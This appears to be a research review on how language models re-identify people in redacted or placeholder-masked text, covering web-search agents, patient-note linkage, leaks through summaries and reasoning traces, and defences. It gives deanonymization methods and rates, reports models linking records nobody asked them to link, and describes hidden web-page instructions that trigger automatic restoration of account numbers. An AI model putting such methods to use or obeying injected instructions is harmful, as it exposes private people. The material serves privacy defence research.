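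Artificial names are among the clues that models mention when judging whether a prompt is a test. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models whether prompts were tests and sorted their reasons. Test-like formatting and artificial-looking details, such as mock websites, together made up over 90% of the reasons from models with fewer than 5 billion parameters and about 60% from the largest models tested, which had 12 to 14 billion. These figures don't show how much names matter on their own, and the study did not test privacy placeholders.

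Surrogates can look artificial too. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) includes instructions for scoring how realistic test scenarios are. Scenarios get low marks for a chief executive called "John Smith" or a phone number made up of fives. Software that inserts such details into records could make real conversations look invented.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tried to make tests more realistic. In Petri, one model acts out invented situations to test how another behaves. Anthropic rewrote the scenarios to include specific, varied names and places, removed wording that implied nobody was watching, and made opportunities for bad behaviour less obvious. It also added a program that rejects implausible messages before the tested model sees them.

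On Claude models, the new scenarios reduced how often the model said it was being tested, with a median relative drop of 21.7%. The program alone reduced it by 37.2%, and both together by 47.3%. Anthropic made all the changes to the scenarios at once, so the 21.7% drop cannot be attributed to the names alone. The comparison also did not include placeholders.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) tests agents by continuing real sessions. A judge model compares the original session and the continuation each with other real sessions. If it judges the continuation to be real less often than the original, the test has made the session less realistic. Applying the same comparison to a session before and after de-identification would show whether replacing names with placeholders or surrogates makes it look artificial.

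## How hidden identities are recovered, from the text and through the output

The details that make a record look real can also reveal who it is about. Suppose a dental practice asks a model to summarize a complaint. The practice's software replaces the dentist's name with [PERSON_1] but keeps the phrase "a dentist who used to restore lighthouses". It also keeps the receptionist's first name, Summer, because it mistakes the name for the season.

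Text with names removed or replaced can still reveal who someone is in three ways. Someone who obtains the text can deliberately search for a person who matches the remaining details, such as a dentist who restored lighthouses. The model can work out a hidden detail during ordinary work. For example, a manager asks whether staff training reduces complaints, and the answer mentions which employee [PERSON_1] is. The model can also repeat a name the software missed, as in a summary saying that Summer cancelled the appointment.

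Better name detection would prevent only the last of these. The lighthouse phrase contains no name, but it could still identify someone. If a country has 5,000 dentists and 100 of them came from another career, there may be only one who restored lighthouses.

### Wikipedia pages and Swiss rulings in 2023

Early models could identify people covered in their training data, but few others. In *Anonymity at Risk?*, Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023) masked the subject's name in 10,000 Wikipedia biographies and gave models the first 1,000 characters of each. GPT-4 scored 71% and GPT-3.5 scored 52%. The scoring was generous because each model had five guesses and only one part of a name had to match, so "Max Orwell" would count as George Orwell.

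The same study used 7,673 rulings by Switzerland's highest court, which replaces the parties' names before publication. Two small models trained on legal texts, both weak attackers, each identified one person, and it was the same person. The team gave GPT-4 only 50 of the rulings, and it declined to guess. Nobody knows how many people in the other rulings a better attacker could have identified.

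A third test suggested that the models had lacked outside information. Nyffenegger and colleagues had identified the people in seven rulings by hand, using newspaper articles. No model could name any of them from the ruling alone. When software searched a collection of about 1,700 articles and gave GPT-4 the five closest extracts, GPT-4 identified five of the seven people, though it gave the full name only once. This was easier than a real search because the collection held roughly 100 articles about each case, some of which the team had found by searching for the person's name.

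### Agents that search the web

By 2026, a model could search for a person's identity on its own. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. A model summarized each user's posts and removed names, usernames and personal links. The agent then searched the web for the person described.

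It named the right person for 226 users and the wrong one for 25, and almost always gave no name for the rest. Its recall was therefore 67% (226 of 338) and its precision 90% (226 of 251). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

These users were easier to identify than most. They had chosen to link their accounts to their real names, so they may have written more openly than someone who wanted to stay anonymous. The summaries also kept the names of institutions, which redaction software would normally hide.

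Redacted interviews are closer to the documents that hospitals and companies share. Anthropic published 125 interviews with scientists about their use of AI after removing identifying details. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on the 33 scientists who described their past research, and it named 11 of them. The researchers had no list of the true identities but judged nine of the names correct, which gives a recall of 27% and a precision of 82%.

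Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, searched the whole collection of 1,250 interviews, most of them with people in other professions. They counted a match only if repeated runs returned the same person, and found 43 matches, or 3.4% of the interviews. They could not confirm these identities either.

Researchers had a language model write 822 interviews based on public facts about real people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit. The interviews described employers and publications without naming them, and reviewers redacted the direct identifiers that remained. The five best of the 15 model set-ups each identified 47% to 48% of the people.

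That figure is far above 3.4% mainly because everyone in the test had a public web page with matching facts. The risk also varied by occupation. Averaged over all the set-ups, the models confidently and correctly named 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors. A professor's employer, field and publications point to one person, while an actor shares each film credit with the rest of the cast.

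The automatic scoring may have raised the results slightly, because it accepted names that were similar enough to the correct one. By the published formula, "Michael Green" would count as a match for "Michael Brown". Such false matches should be rare, because a model that guesses the wrong person would seldom get the first name right.

None of these newer studies used court rulings, so they don't overturn the Swiss result from 2023. But that result is weak reassurance, because GPT-4 did well once it had the relevant articles.

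### Why searching and cross-checking matter

Without web access, three newer models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash) identified 15% to 28% of the people in Wen and Li's interviews from what they had learned in training. All four models tested both with and without search did better with it. When the right person's name appeared in the search results, the models gave it as their answer 91% of the time, so the hard part is finding the right page.

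Search also helps a model judge its own guesses. An attacker would discard most of the mistakes by keeping only the guesses that a model labelled as high or very high confidence. In six set-ups with search, this raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%. DeepSeek's "very high" confidence guesses were right 99% of the time with search, but only 55% of the time without it.

Another experiment by Lermen and colleagues shows how much cross-checking adds. They tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. The table gives recall in percent at two levels of precision.

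| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Older method, which compares lists of attributes such as city and employer | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Choosing the account whose summary is closest in meaning | 26.3 | 4.4 |
| Having models compare the 100 closest accounts and check the best one | 54.2 | 45.1 |

Matching by similarity alone turns up plausible accounts but isn't a reliable way to choose between them. Two programmers in Leeds who both like climbing will have similar summaries, but a model can rule one out because she graduated in the wrong year.

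A high precision in an experiment can still mean many wrong names in practice, because most people an attacker looks for may not be in the available data. The paper gives a formula for this:

> Precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

Here π is the share of people who have a match to find. TPR is the share of those people whom the attack matches correctly, and FMR is the share it matches to the wrong person. FPIR is the share of people without a match whom the attack still matches to someone.

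Suppose these three rates are 50%, 5% and 2%. If everyone has a match, precision is 91%, because 50 of every 55 answers are right. If only 100 people in 10,000 have a match, the attack gets 50 of them right and 5 wrong, and it also names the wrong person for 198 of the other 9,900. Precision then falls to 20%, because only 50 of the 253 answers are right.

An attacker can compensate by answering only when the evidence is very strong. Lermen and colleagues estimate that if only one user in 10,000 had a match, their method would still find 9% of the matchable users at 90% precision. At that precision, the attack could wrongly name someone for at most about one unmatchable user in a million. The estimate extrapolates far beyond their test, which included only 5,000 unmatchable users. Making no mistakes on 5,000 users would also be consistent with an error rate of one in 2,000, at which nearly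 all the names the attack gave would be wrong.

Naming the wrong person also does harm. In Wen and Li's test, a model sometimes had the right person in its search results but gave a different answer. In 82% of these cases, it named a specific person unconnected to the interview.

### Patient notes and a list of patients

An attacker who already has a list of possible people doesn't need the web. The attacker could be an employee with access to a hospital's registration system, or someone with a stolen copy. In *DIRI*, Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of attack with notes on heart-failure patients in New York. They trained two small neural networks to match each redacted note to a table containing details such as date of birth, gender and address.

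After the most effective of three redaction programs masked over 20% of the text, the networks still matched 9% of the notes to the right patient among several thousand. Random guessing would almost never succeed. In about half of the correct matches among heavily masked notes, a combination of ordinary details identified the patient. For example, one patient was the only person in the database with a particular age, gender and city.

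The 9% may overstate the risk for a typical note. Morris and colleagues chose notes with many identifying details near the beginning, because the networks did much worse on a simpler selection. They also trained the networks on notes redacted by the same program, and an outsider might not have such notes. But the networks were tiny by the standards of 2026, and a larger model might make better use of the clues that remain.

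### Identifications that nobody asked for

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested whether models identify people when the request sounds harmless. Each test used two tables of ten records. One listed people under an identifier, such as a customer number, and the other was anonymous. Exactly one person appeared in both tables and could be identified by shared details such as refund habits.

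The tests used the same tables with three kinds of request. In the harmless version, the user might ask whether customers who write reviews spend more. In the second, the user asked the model to find anyone who was in both tables, and in the third, to find a particular customer in the anonymous table. The results table shows the percentage of 60 tests in which each model linked the right records.

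| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless analysis | 40 | 13 | 77 |
| Find anyone in both tables | 48 | 85 | 92 |
| Find a particular customer | 72 | 85 | 98 |
| Harmless analysis, with a privacy instruction | 5 | 0 | 7 |

No model refused the harmless request, so a system that relies on refusals to protect privacy would have missed every one of these identifications. Refusals were also uncommon when the user openly asked for a match. The highest rate was 25%, for GPT-5 when the clues were times and places and the user specified a target.

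Even the harmless requests gave models some reason to identify people. For example, a model asked whether reviewers spend more has an obvious reason to match reviewers with buyers. But it did not have to do so to complete the task, as GPT-5 identified the person in only 13% of these tests and still scored 0.87 out of 1 for task completion.

The privacy instruction not to use shared details to link the two tables nearly eliminated the accidental identifications. It also lowered the task score from 0.97 to 0.92 for Claude, from 0.87 to 0.77 for GPT-5 and from 0.82 to 0.75 for o4-mini.

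Tables with ten rows are much simpler than real records. Ko and colleagues also tested a case closer to everyday use. They took 30 ChatGPT conversations from their own group of at most 12 people and replaced names, email addresses and file paths with placeholders. They then gave all the conversations to an agent with web search that was explicitly trying to identify the user. The agent correctly named one member of the group by combining the person's location, employer, research topic and career dates, which were scattered over several conversations.

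One identification is little evidence of how often this happens, but it does show a weakness of masking one message at a time. Each message may be safe by itself even though the provider that stores all of them has enough information to identify the sender. Models combine clues in the same way when they infer gender and ethnicity from anonymous résumés, but here the clues identify a single person.

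### Names that survive in a summary

The simplest leak requires no inference. Anthropic uses a system called Clio to study how people use its model Claude without having staff read their messages. Clio has Claude summarize conversations without names or other private details, groups similar summaries, describes each group, and has Claude check the descriptions for privacy.

In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2026, first reported in May 2025), Pham, Kairouz and colleagues rebuilt Clio's summary and checking steps from its published instructions. They used more than 12,000 real but unusual names, each one letter away from the name of something else. "Albanir", a Brazilian name, resembles Albania, and "Adomite" resembles the mineral adamite.

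In the invented conversations, a user asked a chatbot to paraphrase a short text containing one of these names. In half of the tests, the user also asked it to keep the name intact even if it looked like a typo. That request was meant for the chatbot, but the summarizing model sometimes followed it too. The table shows how often the name remained in the summary. The last column shows the average score, from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (does not), that Clio's privacy check gave to summaries that leaked because of the added request.

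| The name resembles | Leaks without the request | Leaks with the request | Privacy score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A place | 7.2% | 29.8% | 1.6 |
| An organization | 0.0% | 0.8% | 2.3 |
| A syndrome | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.6 |
| A mineral | 11.3% | 35.4% | 3.4 |
| A bacterium | 1.0% | 24.9% | 1.7 |
| Nothing (common American names) | 7.6% | 7.6% | 1.4 |

Across the five kinds of unusual name, the average rose from 3.9% to 18.2%. The privacy check would catch many of these leaks, since Clio discards anything that scores below 3, but it would miss many of the mineral-like names, whose average score is above 3. The leaks among common names came mostly from names like Austin and Virginia, which are also places.

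These percentages don't measure how often Clio exposes its users, because few people have such names and fewer ask a chatbot to preserve them. Clio also discards small groups of summaries, so a name that appears in one conversation might not reach the final description. Pham and colleagues did not test those steps.

The team also asked 12 models to find personal details in short, deliberately ambiguous texts. GPT-5 recognized 97% of common names but only 72% of unusual ones. GPT-5 mini and Llama 3.1 8B did best on unusual names, at 86% and 87%, but Llama also reported names that weren't in the texts. Volunteers found the texts hard too, recognizing about two-thirds of a selection of difficult names. People with unusual names therefore get less protection from this kind of software, as do patients with non-American names in hospital notes.

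### Details in the reasoning and in the agent's notes

A personal detail that redaction misses can appear in text the user never reads. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies may log this reasoning. In *Safer Reasoning Traces*, Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) gave six models from 2024 and 2025 an invented personal detail, such as a phone number, and then asked for it. The models were supposed to withhold it.

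On average, the models revealed the detail in 52.3% of the tests when asked plainly and in 86.3% when asked to reason step by step. The share of social security numbers that Llama 3.3 revealed rose from 4% to 100%.

The test exaggerates the danger in ordinary use because the user asked for the detail directly. The step-by-step question also told the model to recall the earlier conversation and put its final answer in a fixed format, so some of the increase may have come from those instructions. The results show that telling a model to withhold a detail is unreliable, but they don't show how often it reveals one that nobody requested.

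How well an output filter works depends on the model whose output it checks. Claude Opus, acting as a judge, caught 85% of the leaks on average, and simple text patterns caught 41%. A small entity-recognition program did best on a score that gave more weight to dangerous details such as card numbers. None of the filters worked well on DeepSeek-R1, whose long reasoning may have disguised the details. Placeholders prevent leaks of every detail the software detects, because a model that has only seen [CARD_1] can't write the card number anywhere.

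Agents copy details to even more places. An assistant that processes an expense claim may put the supplier's address into a search, save it in its memory and send it to an accounting program. In *BodhiPromptShield*, Ma, Wu and Yan (2026) tested software that replaces such details before the agent copies them. On 200 agent tasks from an existing privacy benchmark, the rate at which exact identifiers appeared in the agent's final action fell from 13.7% to between 2.1% and 3.1%, depending on the kind of replacement. The remaining leaks matter because a final action is often a message to another person.

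### Checking the answer after restoration

Restoring the real names in the model's output can undo all of this protection. Suppose the dental practice asks for a notice to all staff about complaints, and the model writes, "[PERSON_1] will receive extra training." A privacy filter that runs at this point finds nothing to flag. The software then uses the key to replace the placeholder, and all staff read that Dr Maya Lind will receive extra training.

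The model and the software both worked correctly, and the same restoration would be right in a private letter to Dr Lind. Whether a name belongs in the text depends on who will read it, which the key does not record. The check therefore has to come after restoration and take the recipient into account. A stricter design would restore only the details that the recipient may see.

An attacker can also use malicious text to exploit automatic restoration. An agent might read a web page with hidden instructions to send [ACCOUNT_1] to an outside address. The model has never seen the account number, but the software would insert it before the message is sent. Ma and colleagues list instructions that trigger restoration among the threats to such systems.

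They also found that when the software restored details while the agent was still planning, 51.0% of the protected values were readable in the agent's working text, compared with 1.6% when it waited until an authorized final step. The share in the agent's own output fell less, from 4.8% to 2.7%. Waiting lowered the helpfulness score by 0.11 points. Late restoration keeps details out of searches, memories and logs, but the final message contains the same names either way, so it still needs its own check.

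### Testing a text before releasing it

The most direct way to find out whether a text identifies someone is to try to identify them from it before releasing it. *Truthful Text Sanitization Guided by Inference Attacks* (Pilán, Manzanares-Salor and colleagues, 2024) makes this test part of the redaction. For each sensitive detail, a small model proposes several generalizations, such as "a city in northern Norway", "a city in Norway" and "a city in Europe" for "Tromsø". The model then tries to guess the original from each generalization and the surrounding text. If it guesses Tromsø from the first but not from the second, the software uses "a city in Norway".

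This keeps as much information as the test allows, and unlike a surrogate, it keeps only true information. Compared with deleting the details, it raised the risk of re-identification by less than one percentage point on a standard collection of texts. But the attacker was the same small model, Mistral 7B, and it could not search the web. The test also measures only whether someone can guess each hidden detail, not whether they can identify the person. For example, a reader might never guess "Tromsø" but could still identify the person if only one dentist in Norway has restored lighthouses.

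Wen and Li compared several defences against models that could search the web. They used 143 of their invented interviews, each of which at least one of 12 set-ups (one without web search) had identified before any further changes.

| Defence | Text changed | Average identified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Masking names, places and similar details with Presidio | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| The same masking, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% |
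| Paraphrasing the passages that gave people away | 0.91% | 48.4% |
| Removing those passages | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Replacing true facts with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |
| Telling the model to protect privacy | 0% | 21.6% |

After ordinary masking, at least one set-up still identified 85.3% of the people. The near-zero recovery rate in Jathanna's test of SurrogateShield therefore doesn't guarantee anonymity, because the details that software leaves unchanged can be enough to identify someone.

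False facts protected more people, but some models attributed the contradictions to transcription errors and still named the right person. The instruction to protect privacy had the largest effect, but a deliberate attacker would leave it out. The instruction also restrained the models' answers more than their searches. In 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, its searches had already returned it, so a log of those searches would contain it.

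Removing the revealing passages is the most promising of these defences for text that must stay factually accurate. A small model trained on records of successful attacks learned to find these passages. It removed about six times as much text as Presidio, though still less than 3% of the total.

Such a small percentage can be misleading, since the passage that identifies a scientist often describes their research, which may be why someone reads the interview. Wen and Li did not measure how useful the interviews were afterwards. Paraphrasing the passages would keep more of their content, but the models identified 48% of the people after paraphrasing, instead of 35%.

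Hospitals face the same trade-off. Morris and colleagues suggest that hospitals use their method as an audit, masking more text until the networks identify few enough patients. If the limit were 1% of patients, masking a fifth of the text would not have been enough for the notes they studied, and masking more would remove even more of the medical content.

The result of such a test also depends on how it measures inference. Ma and colleagues asked people which protected facts a reader could still work out. They said all of them from the original texts, and between 24% and 53% after replacement. A word-overlap score and a judge model both indicated that the facts were still there, and the judge agreed with the people barely more often than chance. The judge in Jeon and colleagues' study of redacted texts made few errors, so automatic judges can work, but each one needs to be checked against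 human answers first.

A text that passes a re-identification test with one model can also fail with a newer one. On the 143 interviews, GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025, identified 42% of the people when it could search the web. GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, identified 95% at its highest reasoning setting. A hospital or court that had tested its texts only with the older model would have published many that the newer one can trace to a person, and it couldn't take back the copies others had made.
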